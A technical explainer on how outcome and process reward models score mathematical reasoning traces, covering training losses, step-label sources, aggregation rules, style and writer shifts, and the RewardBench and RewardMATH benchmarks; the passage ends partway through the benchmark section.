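# How reward models score reasoning written in an unfamiliar style

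## Reward models, reasoning traces and what counts as a change of style

A reward model is a model trained to score another model's output. Developers use one when they need to judge more outputs than people could read. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) dates the use of reward models in training language models to around 2022, when developers trained them on people's preferences between replies. Reward models for reasoning have the narrower task of scoring whether a piece of mathematics, code or argument is correct, and often whether each step is correct.

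Reward models score reasoning traces, the written steps by which a person or model reaches an answer. They learn from example traces written in particular styles, so their scores may depend on the style as well as the reasoning, though how much is an open question. Most of the published evidence comes from mathematics and from open reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It may not apply to other subjects or to the private models of large companies.

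### What the scores are for

In best-of-N, the simplest use of a reward model, a language model samples N solutions to one problem, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) sampled 1,860 solutions per problem from a model based on GPT-4. Their best reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

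In guided generation, the reward model scores partial solutions, and the search extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Developers also use scores to select training data, keeping the solutions or steps that score well to train the next model. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. In *Math-Shepherd*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) rewarded the model Mistral-7B after every step, which raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

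Some of these uses require more of the score than others. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores within one problem. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.2 from the score of every solution in an unfamiliar style. If all N candidates share that style, the same candidate still wins. But a filter with a fixed threshold would reject good solutions, and the model could rank candidates in mixed styles incorrectly.

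Where developers know the right answer, they can skip the reward model and check the answer with a rule. If the model's final answer is 14 and the reference answer is 14, the rule marks it correct whatever the style of the reasoning. But the rule needs a reference answer and usually doesn't evaluate the intermediate steps, which is why Liu and colleagues still see a role for learned scores.

### One problem, three solutions

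The labelling screen in Lightman and colleagues shows a short algebra problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is three times its numerator minus 7. What is the numerator? Below are three solutions, written as illustrations and not taken from any dataset. The first is in the manner of a person in a hurry:

> Let the numerator be x. Then 5x = 2(3x − 7), so x = 14.

Many language models would write something closer to this:

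> Step 1. Let x be the numerator. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
>
> Step 2. The fraction equals 2/5, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
>
> Step 3. Cross-multiply to get 5x = 2(3x − 7).
>
> Step 4. Expand the right-hand side: 5x = 6x − 14.
>
> Step 5. Solve for x. The numerator is 14.

The last is a thinking trace, the long, loosely organised reasoning that a reasoning model writes before its final response. The final response would look much like the numbered solution. Real thinking traces are much longer than this one.

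> Okay, call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 7, so x = 7. Hmm, let me check that. The denominator would be 14, and 7/14 is 1/2, not 2/5. Wait, the 2 has to multiply the 7 as well. It should be 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14. I'll check again. 3·14 − 7 = 35, and 14/35 = 2/5, so the answer is 14.

All three solutions reach the correct answer, so someone who needs only the answer would give them all full marks. A strict marker would deduct marks from the thinking trace for the incorrect 6x − 7, even though it is corrected a few lines later. Another marker might deduct marks from the terse solution for skipping the algebra. Each of these marking policies has a counterpart among the reward models in use.

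### Outcome reward models, process reward models and generative verifiers

An outcome reward model (ORM) takes the problem and the whole solution as input and returns one score $r$ between 0 and 1. Developers train it only on whether the final answer is right, with a label $y$ of 1 or 0. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\mathrm{ORM}} = -\left[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

The loss is near zero when $r$ is close to $y$, and it grows without limit as $r$ approaches the wrong label. Some ORMs are trained on pairs of solutions instead, with the loss $-\log\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-})$, where $r^{+}$ is the score of the better solution, $r^{-}$ is the score of the worse one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score has no fixed meaning on its own.

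The ORM label for the algebra problem is 1 in all three cases. A weakness of this label is that bad reasoning can also reach the right answer. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read model-written solutions step by step. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

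A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. For step $t$ its input is the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and its output is a score $r_t$. The loss is the same cross-entropy, summed over the $T$ labelled steps:

$$L_{\mathrm{PRM}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right]$$

In practice, a PRM produces all the scores in one pass over the whole solution, each at the last token (word fragment) of its step. A step's score normally depends only on the text up to that point, so the correction three paragraphs after the one with 6x − 7 doesn't affect that paragraph's score.

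A generative verifier writes out its own check before giving a verdict. In the version that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, built, the input is the problem $q$, the solution $s$ and an instruction to verify step by step. The output is a written check that ends in "Yes" or "No", and the score is the probability of "Yes" at that point. The loss is the ordinary one for language models, applied to the tokens $v_1, \dots, v_L$ of the check and verdict:

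$$L_{\mathrm{GV}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(v_i \mid q, s, v_{<i})$$

Because a single check can contain mistakes, the team averaged the score over 32 sampled checks. One of their examples is a word problem about two streaming services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution used $10 as the price of the pair instead of each service, so its answer was $8 instead of $16. A conventional reward model gave this wrong solution 0.999, and the generative verifier gave it 0.0015. The example is favourable, but the average gain was also large. On GSM8K, best-of-N selection with the verifier raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

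A generative verifier can also write a verdict on each step and stop at the first wrong step, as *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes. On the thinking trace above, a verifier that followed this procedure correctly would stop at the second paragraph and answer "No".

### Where step labels come from

ORM labels are very easy to produce, since a script can compare answers. Step labels are harder to get. They come from three main sources, each with its own body of traces.

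In PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, people labelled solutions written almost entirely by a single GPT-4-based model. The training set holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers could enter their own step when every suggested step was bad. The team chose which solutions to show the labellers, and favoured wrong ones that the current reward model scored highly. Only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset end correctly.

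The instructions told labellers to give a step a negative label unless it was appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contained only easily verified computation. A labeller who follows that rule might mark down a correct step because it skips too much working to check at a glance. So the labels contain a preference about style before any reward model learns from them.

Rollout labels are calculated instead of being assigned by a human marker. Shao and colleagues take a solution up to step $t$ and have a model, the completer, finish it $N$ times, with $N = 8$. If $k$ of the $N$ completions reach the right answer, the soft label is $k/N$, and the hard label is 1 when $k$ is at least 1. Language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters wrote around 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH, and a different model, LLemma-7B, completed them. A rollout label therefore depends on both the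 model that wrote the step and the model that continued from it.

To get labels from a judging model, researchers prompt a large language model to mark each step of a solution right or wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge 860,000 solutions from Qwen2-Math-Instruct models. Lee and colleagues used labels from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across 14 fields. In both cases, the judge belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the solutions, which may make them easier to judge than solutions from an unrelated model.

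The Qwen team also compared the three sources by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. They measured how well each version found errors on ProcessBench, where the F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions.

| Label source | Solutions | F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
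| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the two measures. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach right answers through flawed steps, which best-of-N credits and a good error-finder marks down. The judge and rollouts can be compared directly because both label the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels are for different solutions by a different writer, so the size of their advantage is harder to interpret. The judge and rollouts agreed on where the error was in about 40% of the solutions, and a reward model trained on only those solutions did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels.

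Newer work has improved judge labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that repeated checking by one judge model, Qwen3-32B, raised the trained reward model's F1 from 63.9 to 67.5 without reference answers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that try to infer step scores from outcomes, without step labels. Explicit step labels still help on ProcessBench, though. A model trained with the new method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) beats the Qwen team's released PRM by 4.2% on the MATH portion, but the Qwen model, which was trained on many more step labels, remains ahead overall.

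None of the large training sets described here consists of human-written solutions or of long thinking traces. Of the three solutions to the algebra problem, only the numbered one looks like typical training data.

The labelling methods also disagree about the thinking trace. A PRM800K labeller would mark the paragraph with 6x − 7 as negative and stop there, so the repair would get no label. A judging model given the same instructions would probably do the same. Rollouts could give that paragraph either label, since the hard label is 1 if even one of eight completions corrects the slip and reaches 14. Zheng and colleagues justify stopping at the first error on the grounds that a later step can follow validly from a false premise, as "So x = 7" does here, which makes its correctness debatable. Lee and colleagues note that many PRM designs instead assume that every step after the first wrong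 one is also wrong. Under that assumption, the last paragraph of the thinking trace counts as wrong, although its check is sound and the outcome label for the same text is 1.

### Cutting a trace into steps and combining the scores

A PRM needs a rule for where steps begin and end, and the usual one is to split the text at double newlines, the blank lines between paragraphs. By that rule, the terse solution has one step, the numbered solution five and the thinking trace six. The steps therefore depend on how the text was laid out. Zheng and colleagues found that some models inserted blank lines so often that the steps were fragments, while others ran several steps together. For ProcessBench, they removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones at logical breaks. This made the labels more consistent, but it also removed from the benchmark a variation in formatting that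 occurs all the time in use.

Liu and colleagues describe other ways to split reasoning into steps, including scoring every token, merging neighbouring steps, and placing the cuts according to a model's confidence. Most of the published PRMs discussed here split at blank lines or single newlines.

An aggregation rule turns step scores into one score for the solution. The minimum is the lowest step score, $\min_t r_t$. The mean is the average, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_t$. The last-step rule uses only $r_T$. Some teams multiply all the step scores. If each score is the probability that its step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that every step is right. The scores in this table are invented, but a PRM trained on step correctness might give the three solutions scores like these.

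| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Mean | Last step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Numbered | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Thinking trace | 0.95, 0.10, 0.05, 0.60, 0.90, 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.002 |

The thinking trace scores close to zero under the minimum rule and close to one under the last-step rule. Multiplying the step scores ranks the terse solution above the numbered one, even though every numbered step scored higher, because the numbered solution has five scores to multiply and the terse one has only one. Lightman and colleagues used the product and noted this slight bias against longer solutions. The choice of rule made little difference in their tests (78.2% with the product, 77.6% with the minimum), where all the candidates came from one model and had the same format.

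Which rule makes sense for combining step scores depends on what the labels mean. If each score is the chance that the step is correct, taking the minimum or product of the scores is reasonable. A score from a PRM trained on rollouts estimates the chance of eventual success from that step, so the last score already reflects the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, and that the opposite held for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

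### What belongs to style

Reasoning style is everything about a trace that can vary while its mathematical content stays the same. Five dimensions cover most of what differs between the three solutions, or could:

- Length and number of steps. The terse solution has one step and the thinking trace has six.
- Order. A solution could open with "The numerator is 14, since 14/35 = 2/5" and justify the equation afterwards.
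- Layout and symbols. The same equation can appear in typeset notation, in plain characters, or in words ("five x equals six x minus fourteen"), with or without "Step 4" in front.
- Hedging and confidence. "So x = 14" and "I think x should be 14" make the same mathematical claim.
- Linear or backtracking structure. The numbered solution goes straight to the answer, while the thinking trace doubles back.

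Language models differ in these ways by family and size. Liu and colleagues contrast Llama models, which tend to write fewer and more structured steps, with Qwen models, which write at greater length. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) adds that small models tend to write very short chains of reasoning, while large ones tend to write clearer and more accurate steps. Models that write more clearly are often also better at mathematics, so comparing existing models makes it hard to separate the effect of style from that of accuracy.

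The definition is hard to apply to two of the three traces in the example. The thinking trace contains a false equation that the other two lack, so strictly its mathematical content is different, and it counts as equally good only if a trace is judged by where it ends up. A cleaner test of backtracking would use a trace that includes hesitation and a recheck of a correct line before continuing. The shortest trace raises a different problem, because a brief solution can omit a step that the argument needs. The ProcessBench guidelines count a missing justification as an error when it affects the validity of the solution. The algebra missing here is trivial, but in an olympiad proof two experts could reasonably disagree about whether a skipped step is acceptable brevity or a gap in the argument.

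### Style shift, writer shift and question shift

A style shift is a difference in how reasoning traces are written between a reward model's training and its use. For example, a model trained on numbered solutions might have to score a terse solution that differs in presentation but has the same problem and mathematics.

In a question shift, the problems a reward model scores differ in content from those it was trained on. For example, a model trained on fractions and percentages might later score olympiad number theory. The rollout-trained model in the comparison above had an F1 of 74.0 on GSM8K and 19.8 on Omni-MATH.

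A writer shift is a difference in which model continues the traces, and it can occur without any change to the text. For example, if a weak completer expands the bracket in 5x = 2(3x − 7) correctly in two runs out of eight, the line's soft rollout label is 0.25. If a strong completer succeeds every time, the label is 1. A reward model trained on the weak completer's labels would then underrate the line when a strong model is writing. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) offers this explanation for why reward models trained on data from Mistral-MetaMath-7b gave smaller gains on solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. Human labels don't depend on a completer, but they are still made on a particular writer's text. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) suggests that the GPT-4 samples in PRM800K may not match the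 output of Google's PaLM 2 models, and uses rollout labels made for PaLM 2 instead.

In practice, the shifts tend to occur together. When a reward model trained on Qwen solutions scores Llama solutions, both the style and the writer change, and the literature's usual terms for this ("response OOD" and "step OOD", where OOD means out of distribution) cover both. Harder questions also change the style, as solutions in ProcessBench average about 5 steps on GSM8K and 7 to 9 on the two olympiad-level sets. Deliberate edits can also change more than style. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing certain words in the responses with random ones cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.69%, but a random word can change a sentence's meaning as well as its style. A test of style alone has to keep the problem, the mathematics and the model that would continue the trace fixed, and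 few published comparisons between solution writers keep all three fixed.

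## Theory: why a learned score may not carry over to a new style

Developers train a reward model on one set of traces and use it on others, so they rely on its scores generalising. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, warned that machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs from their training distribution. They considered this problem worse for the reward model than for the policy, because fine-tuning can sometimes correct a policy as long as the reward model still works.

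For PRMs, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning*, derived a guarantee with the same limitation. Suppose that $n$ labelled traces come independently from some distribution. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the PRM's average error on new traces from that distribution exceeds its average error on the training traces by at most

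$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

Here $P$ is a distribution over the model's parameters, chosen before training, $Q$ is the distribution after training, and KL measures how far apart they are. More data makes the bound tighter, but only for traces from the same source as the training data. If the training set consists of numbered solutions, the bound does not cover thinking traces.

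Models often generalise further than theory guarantees, so the lack of a guarantee isn't itself a reason to expect failure. But there are at least four more specific reasons to expect it, and they imply different kinds of error.

### A bonus for style

The loss for pairs of solutions comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which $\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-})$ is the probability that the first solution is the better one. Split the score of a solution into two parts:

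$$r = c + b\,s$$

The first part, $c$, reflects the mathematics. The second is a style term, where $s$ is 1 for a verbose solution and 0 for a terse one, and $b$ is the bonus for verbosity. A good reward model would have $b=0$. But training minimises the average pairwise loss $L$, whose slope with respect to the bonus is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-})\right)\left(s^{+}-s^{-}\right)\right]$$

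The first factor is large for pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, so the bonus grows if the better solution in those pairs tends to be the verbose one. If the model could reliably judge correctness from the mathematics, the first factor would be close to zero and the bonus would hardly grow. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry models usually can't do this, because checking a mathematical answer takes symbolic work, and that they rely instead on proxies such as the amount of detail. *DynaCF* (2026) warns that pairwise training can encourage shortcuts when superficial differences correlate with the labels.

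Suppose the model can't judge the mathematics at all in a set of pairs, each with one terse and one verbose solution, and the verbose one is better in 73% of them. The loss on these pairs is lowest when the bonus $b$ for the verbose solution satisfies $\sigma(b)=0.73$, which gives $b=\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx 1.0$.

Now let a correct solution have $c=1.0$ and a wrong one $c=0.4$, and add the bonus of 1.0 to whichever is verbose.

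| Pair | Correct solution | Wrong solution | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terse | 1.0 | 0.4 | Correct |
| Both verbose | 2.0 | 1.4 | Correct |
| Correct verbose, wrong terse | 2.0 | 0.4 | Correct |
| Correct terse, wrong verbose | 1.0 | 1.4 | Wrong |

The bonus reverses the order only when the wrong solution is verbose and the correct one is terse. It helps when the correct solution is verbose and the wrong one is terse, which is more common in this training set, so on a test set with the same mix of styles the bonus could be mistaken for skill at judging correctness. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) makes the general point that once a spurious feature stops tracking the preferred response, the model ranks pairs correctly much less often than it did on data like its training set.

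The gap is 0.6 whether both solutions are terse or both are verbose. A change of style is a level shift if it moves every score by the same amount, as in the earlier example of subtracting 0.2, and a ranking loss if it puts wrong solutions above correct ones. Training on pairs doesn't determine the level of the scores, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same preference probabilities, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

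For PRMs, a shift that lowers all step scores can worsen the ranking of solutions when the scores are combined. Suppose one solution has a single step scored 0.70 and another has two steps scored 0.85 each. Under the product rule, the longer solution ranks higher, 0.72 to 0.70. If an unfamiliar style lowers the log-odds of every step by 2, the short solution scores 0.24 and the long one 0.19, so the order flips. The minimum and last-step rules don't have this problem, because lowering all the log-odds equally keeps the step scores in the same order.

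An unfamiliar style could also weaken the $c$ part if the reward model is worse at spotting errors in that style. Suppose each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a gap of 0.6 between correct and wrong solutions, the correct one scores higher about 92% of the time. If the new style shrinks the gap to 0.2, that rate falls to 68%, even when every candidate has the same style. A drop in ranking accuracy among candidates of one style therefore points to a weaker signal, since a simple style bonus can't explain it.

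The bonus also undermines a second result from Song and colleagues, a lower bound on how often best-of-N picks a correct answer. The bound assumes that the errors in the candidates' scores are independent and average zero, but a style bonus shifts the errors of all the verbose candidates upward. Sampling more candidates can then make a correct pick less likely. Suppose a writer's correct solutions are all terse, and each sample has a 5% chance of being a verbose wrong solution that outscores them. The chance of sampling at least one such solution is 34% with 8 samples and 96% with 64.

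### Whose success the score predicts

PRMs trained on rollout labels have a different problem, the writer shift. As *SCAN* (2025) points out, these PRMs estimate how likely the completer is to reach the right answer, but a different model may continue the solution when the PRM is used.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this problem from ordinary prediction error. Let $r$ be the PRM's score for a partial solution. Let $q_1$ be the probability that writer 1, whose rollouts supplied the labels, reaches the right answer from there, and let $q_2$ be the same probability for writer 2, who will actually continue. Then

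$$r-q_2 = (r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2)$$

Suppose the score is 0.80, writer 1 succeeds 75% of the time and writer 2 succeeds 40% of the time. The score is 0.40 too high for writer 2. Of that error, 0.05 is the PRM's error about writer 1 and 0.35 comes from the change of writer. More training on writer 1's rollouts could remove only the 0.05.

Qiao and colleagues tested the two parts separately, using multimodal models and problems with images. They trained a PRM based on the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3. When the writer stayed the same, the PRM's errors centred on zero for familiar held-out problems and were substantially larger on a geometry dataset excluded from training. They then had a weaker model, the 2-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, continue each partial solution 16 times. The PRM's scores were then too high on average on familiar problems, and more so on unfamiliar ones. The familiar problems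 give clearer evidence of a writer effect, because on the unfamiliar set the weaker model also wrote the partial solutions, so the questions, the style and the writer all changed together.

The type of rollout label also matters. A hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, so with eight continuations that each succeed with probability $q$, the chance of a 1 is $1-(1-q)^8$. On an easy step, where one writer succeeds 75% of the time and another 40%, the chances are over 99.9% and 98%, so the hard label barely distinguishes them. On a harder step, where they succeed 25% and 2% of the time, the chances are 90% and 15%, so the label distinguishes them much more clearly.

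A change of writer probably won't lower every success rate by the same amount, so it can change which partial solution is most likely to succeed, not just cause a level shift. For example, a problem might have a short start that leaves a difficult step for later and a long, routine one. Writer 1 might succeed 75% of the time from the short start and 65% from the routine one, while writer 2 succeeds 40% of the time from the short start and 60% from the routine one. A PRM that predicted writer 1's success rates perfectly would favor the short start, which is the worse choice for writer 2. Terse partial solutions may be especially prone to this problem, since they can leave more of the work to whoever continues.

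The effect should fade as a solution nears its end, because there is less left to write. Once the answer is written, both writers have the same success rate. So a change of writer matters more for guided generation, which scores partial solutions, than for best-of-N with the last-step rule. But the outcome of a thinking trace may stay uncertain until late. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) reports that when thinking traces from two 30-billion-parameter models were cut off after 90% of their length and continued afresh, the new ending sometimes changed whether the result was correct, in both directions.

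### Nothing after the first error counts

Lightman and colleagues had two reasons for stopping their labels at the first wrong step. Stopping there kept the comparison with ORMs simple, since the PRM's only extra information was the location of the first mistake. It also kept the labeling effort similar, because when a solution's answer is hard to check, a person judging the solution has to find its first mistake anyway. Neither reason concerns the quality of the later steps.

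The convention has since become part of the formal definition of the task. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, give each partial solution an error label $e_t$, which is 1 if the first $t$ steps contain a mistake. It follows that

$$e_{t+1} \ge e_t$$

so a solution that has gone wrong stays wrong, whatever comes next. Their main analysis leaves out self-correction, which they handle in an appendix. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses the position of the first error as the label. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) treats the convention as a design goal. Its reward model aims to keep scores low for every step after the first error, and the paper criticises another model for giving high scores after a fatal one.

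A five-step trace might contain a mistake in step 2, correct it in step 3 and finish properly. A PRM trained without labels beyond the first error has to extrapolate, and it might score the later steps on their merits. A PRM trained to treat every step after the first error as wrong should keep its scores low. The scores below are invented.

| PRM's behaviour after the error | Step scores | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
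|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores recover | 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.774 | 0.97 |
| Scores stay low | 0.95, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Suppose the self-correcting trace competes with a wrong solution that scores 0.60 on every step. If its scores recover, it loses under the minimum rule but wins under the other two. If its scores stay low, it loses under all three, so switching to the last-step rule no longer helps.

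A strict marker would agree with the low scores, but if the goal is to pick right answers, the convention penalises a habit of presentation. When two writers make the same slip and the same correction, the one who leaves the slip on the page, as in a thinking trace, scores lower than the one who deletes it, as in a final response.

Lee and colleagues looked for this effect in the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, which make up 15.3% of the cases. PRMs were particularly bad at predicting the outcome of these solutions. Moving from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, possibly because larger PRMs follow the convention more closely. However, the test checks only the final answer, so it includes solutions that reached the right answer without correcting the mistake, which a PRM should reject. The result fits the effect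 expected from the convention, but it overstates how often PRMs miss a real recovery.

### Errors that add up with length

A PRM makes a judgement at every step, so a longer trace gives it more chances to be wrong. Lee and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct given that the earlier steps are, and let $\hat u_t$ be the PRM's estimate. With the product rule, the true score of a $T$-step trace is $\prod_t u_t$ and the estimated score is $\prod_t \hat u_t$. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the total error is

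$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = \log \hat u_t - \log u_t$$

Each $\delta_t$ consists of a systematic part and a random part $\xi_t$ with mean zero. The average squared error is at least the variance of the summed random parts, which for a given trace is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Var}(\xi_t) + 2\sum_{s<t}\mathrm{Cov}(\xi_s,\xi_t)$$

Lee and colleagues assume that each variance is at least $\sigma^2$ and that the covariances add up to no less than $-\gamma T$, so that errors at different steps don't cancel out too much. This gives

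$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2-2\gamma)\,T$$

If $\sigma^2 > 2\gamma$, which they also assume, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. For example, with $\sigma=0.05$ and $\gamma=0$, the typical error in the logarithm is at least 0.16 for 10 steps and 0.5 for 100, so the product is typically off by a factor of at least about 1.2 for the shorter trace and 1.6 for the longer one.

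The theorem is less general than it looks. It assumes that a correct last step implies that all the earlier steps were correct, which rules out self-correction. It uses the product rule, although the team's experiments with conventional PRMs used the minimum. A trained PRM also gives the same trace the same score every time, so the random part only makes sense as variation between training runs. The contrast with ORMs comes partly from another assumption. Lee and colleagues prove that an ORM's error stays below a limit that doesn't depend on length, but the proof assumes that its random error has such a limit. An ORM whose random error kept growing with trace length would violate this assumption. Their experiment across 14 fields supports the conclusion better than the theorem does, because it shows PRMs falling behind ORMs as the number of steps grows.

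A simpler calculation gives a better feel for the size of the effect. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines a verifier that checks a trace step by step and rejects it at the first "no". Suppose such a verifier wrongly rejects a correct step with probability $\alpha$, and that these false alarms are independent. The chance that it rejects a fully correct trace of $T$ steps is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^T$$

A checker that rejects a trace if it flags any step, with a false alarm rate of $\alpha=0.02$ per step, rejects about 18% of correct 10-step traces and 87% of correct 100-step traces. Rejecting only 18% of the 100-step traces would require a false alarm rate of 0.2% per step. A PRM with the minimum rule and a fixed threshold behaves the same way, because one low step score is enough to reject the trace. If a writer spreads the same 10 steps over 30 paragraphs, and each paragraph carries the same 2% risk,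 the share of correct traces rejected rises to 45%. Shorter steps may be easier to check, though, so the risk per paragraph could fall.

Independence is the weakest assumption in this calculation. Jia and colleagues describe the partial solutions within a trace as highly dependent and redundant, since each contains all the previous ones and each step builds on earlier steps. They trained a PRM on final-answer labels with a rule that took the highest error probability in the trace. The PRM soon predicted almost no risk of error until the last step, where the predicted risk rose sharply. The complete trace was enough to predict the label, so the model could fit the labels while learning little from the earlier steps.

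False alarms are also likely to cluster by style. Suppose the verifier never raises a false alarm on 90% of correct traces, but the other 10% are in a style that triggers one at 20% of steps. The average rate is still 2% per step.

| Steps in a correct trace | Rejected if alarms are independent | Rejected if alarms cluster in one style |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 30 | 45% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

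Clustering protects most long traces, but the verifier rejects nearly every long trace in the unfamiliar style. Dependence has the opposite effect on the theorem's log-error. If the errors at different steps are all in the same direction, they add up instead of partly cancelling, and the squared error can grow with $T^2$ instead of $T$.

### What each mechanism predicts

The four mechanisms make different predictions about where scores should go wrong.

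| Mechanism | Where to expect errors | Where not to expect them |
|---|---|---|
| Style bonus | Choosing between candidates in different styles, with ORMs as well as PRMs | Choosing between candidates that share a style |
| Change of writer | Early steps, scored too high for a weaker writer and too low for a stronger one | Completed solutions, and PRMs trained on human step labels |
| First-error convention | Traces that show a mistake and then correct it | Traces that hesitate or recheck without making a mistake |
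| Errors adding up | Long correct traces under the minimum or product rule, even in a familiar style | ORMs, if their error really doesn't depend on length |

Some of these predictions are easy to test. To check for a style bonus, researchers can rewrite correct and wrong solutions in the same new style and see whether both scores change by a similar amount. If the correct solutions lose more, the score has become worse at separating correct solutions from wrong ones. To test a change of writer, researchers can keep the partial solution fixed and change the model that continues it. To test the effect of length, they can divide the same text into more or fewer steps.

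A low score for a thinking trace is harder to interpret. The trace is long, it often contains mistakes that the writer later corrects, and it looks unlike most PRM training data, so three of the mechanisms could each explain the score. The test suggested earlier, which uses a trace that rechecks only correct lines, would rule out the first-error convention. Comparing that trace with a direct solution cut into the same number of steps would largely control for length.

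## Benchmarks: human-written against model-written solutions

A reward model's bonus for style is hard to notice when style and correctness are correlated in the test data. The mathematics part of the first widely used benchmark for reward models had this problem. Much of what researchers know about how reward models score human-written solutions comes from attempts to fix it.

### A correct solution by a person, a wrong one by GPT-4

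*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with a better and a worse reply. Its mathematics part has 447 prompts. The better reply is the human-written reference solution, and the worse one is a faulty solution from PRM800K, written by a version of GPT-4 without the usual chat training. The reward model scores each reply separately and gets the pair right if the reference scores higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. *AceMath* (2024) describes accuracy on these pairs as saturated, at more than 95%.

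One problem is to find the smallest positive k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The two-step reference solution factors 240 as 2⁴·3·5, so k must be at least 2²·3²·5² = 900. GPT-4's solution has eight steps, most of them in the first person, and arrives at 225 because it loses a factor of 2 in the second step. The correct solution in this pair is also the shorter one, so anyone could pick it by length without checking the mathematics.

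Kim, Kang and colleagues objected to the benchmark in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) because people often skip steps that a model would write out, so the two solutions in a pair look different whatever their quality. In a follow-up, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), the same group reported that human solutions averaged 218.9 tokens and machine-generated ones averaged 407.1.

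The replacement benchmark, RewardMATH, changes both the correct and the incorrect solutions. GPT-4 rewrites the reference solution in its own words, and several models supply nine wrong solutions. A reward model gets a problem right only if it scores the rewrite above all nine. According to *AceMath*, most reward models got about 30% of the problems right or fewer.

### How much of the drop is due to style

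The 95% and 30% scores aren't on the same scale, because guessing gives 50% with two candidates and 10% with ten. Ties also lower the scores of language models that grade solutions directly. According to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, most of these models outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero because they gave all ten solutions the same grade.

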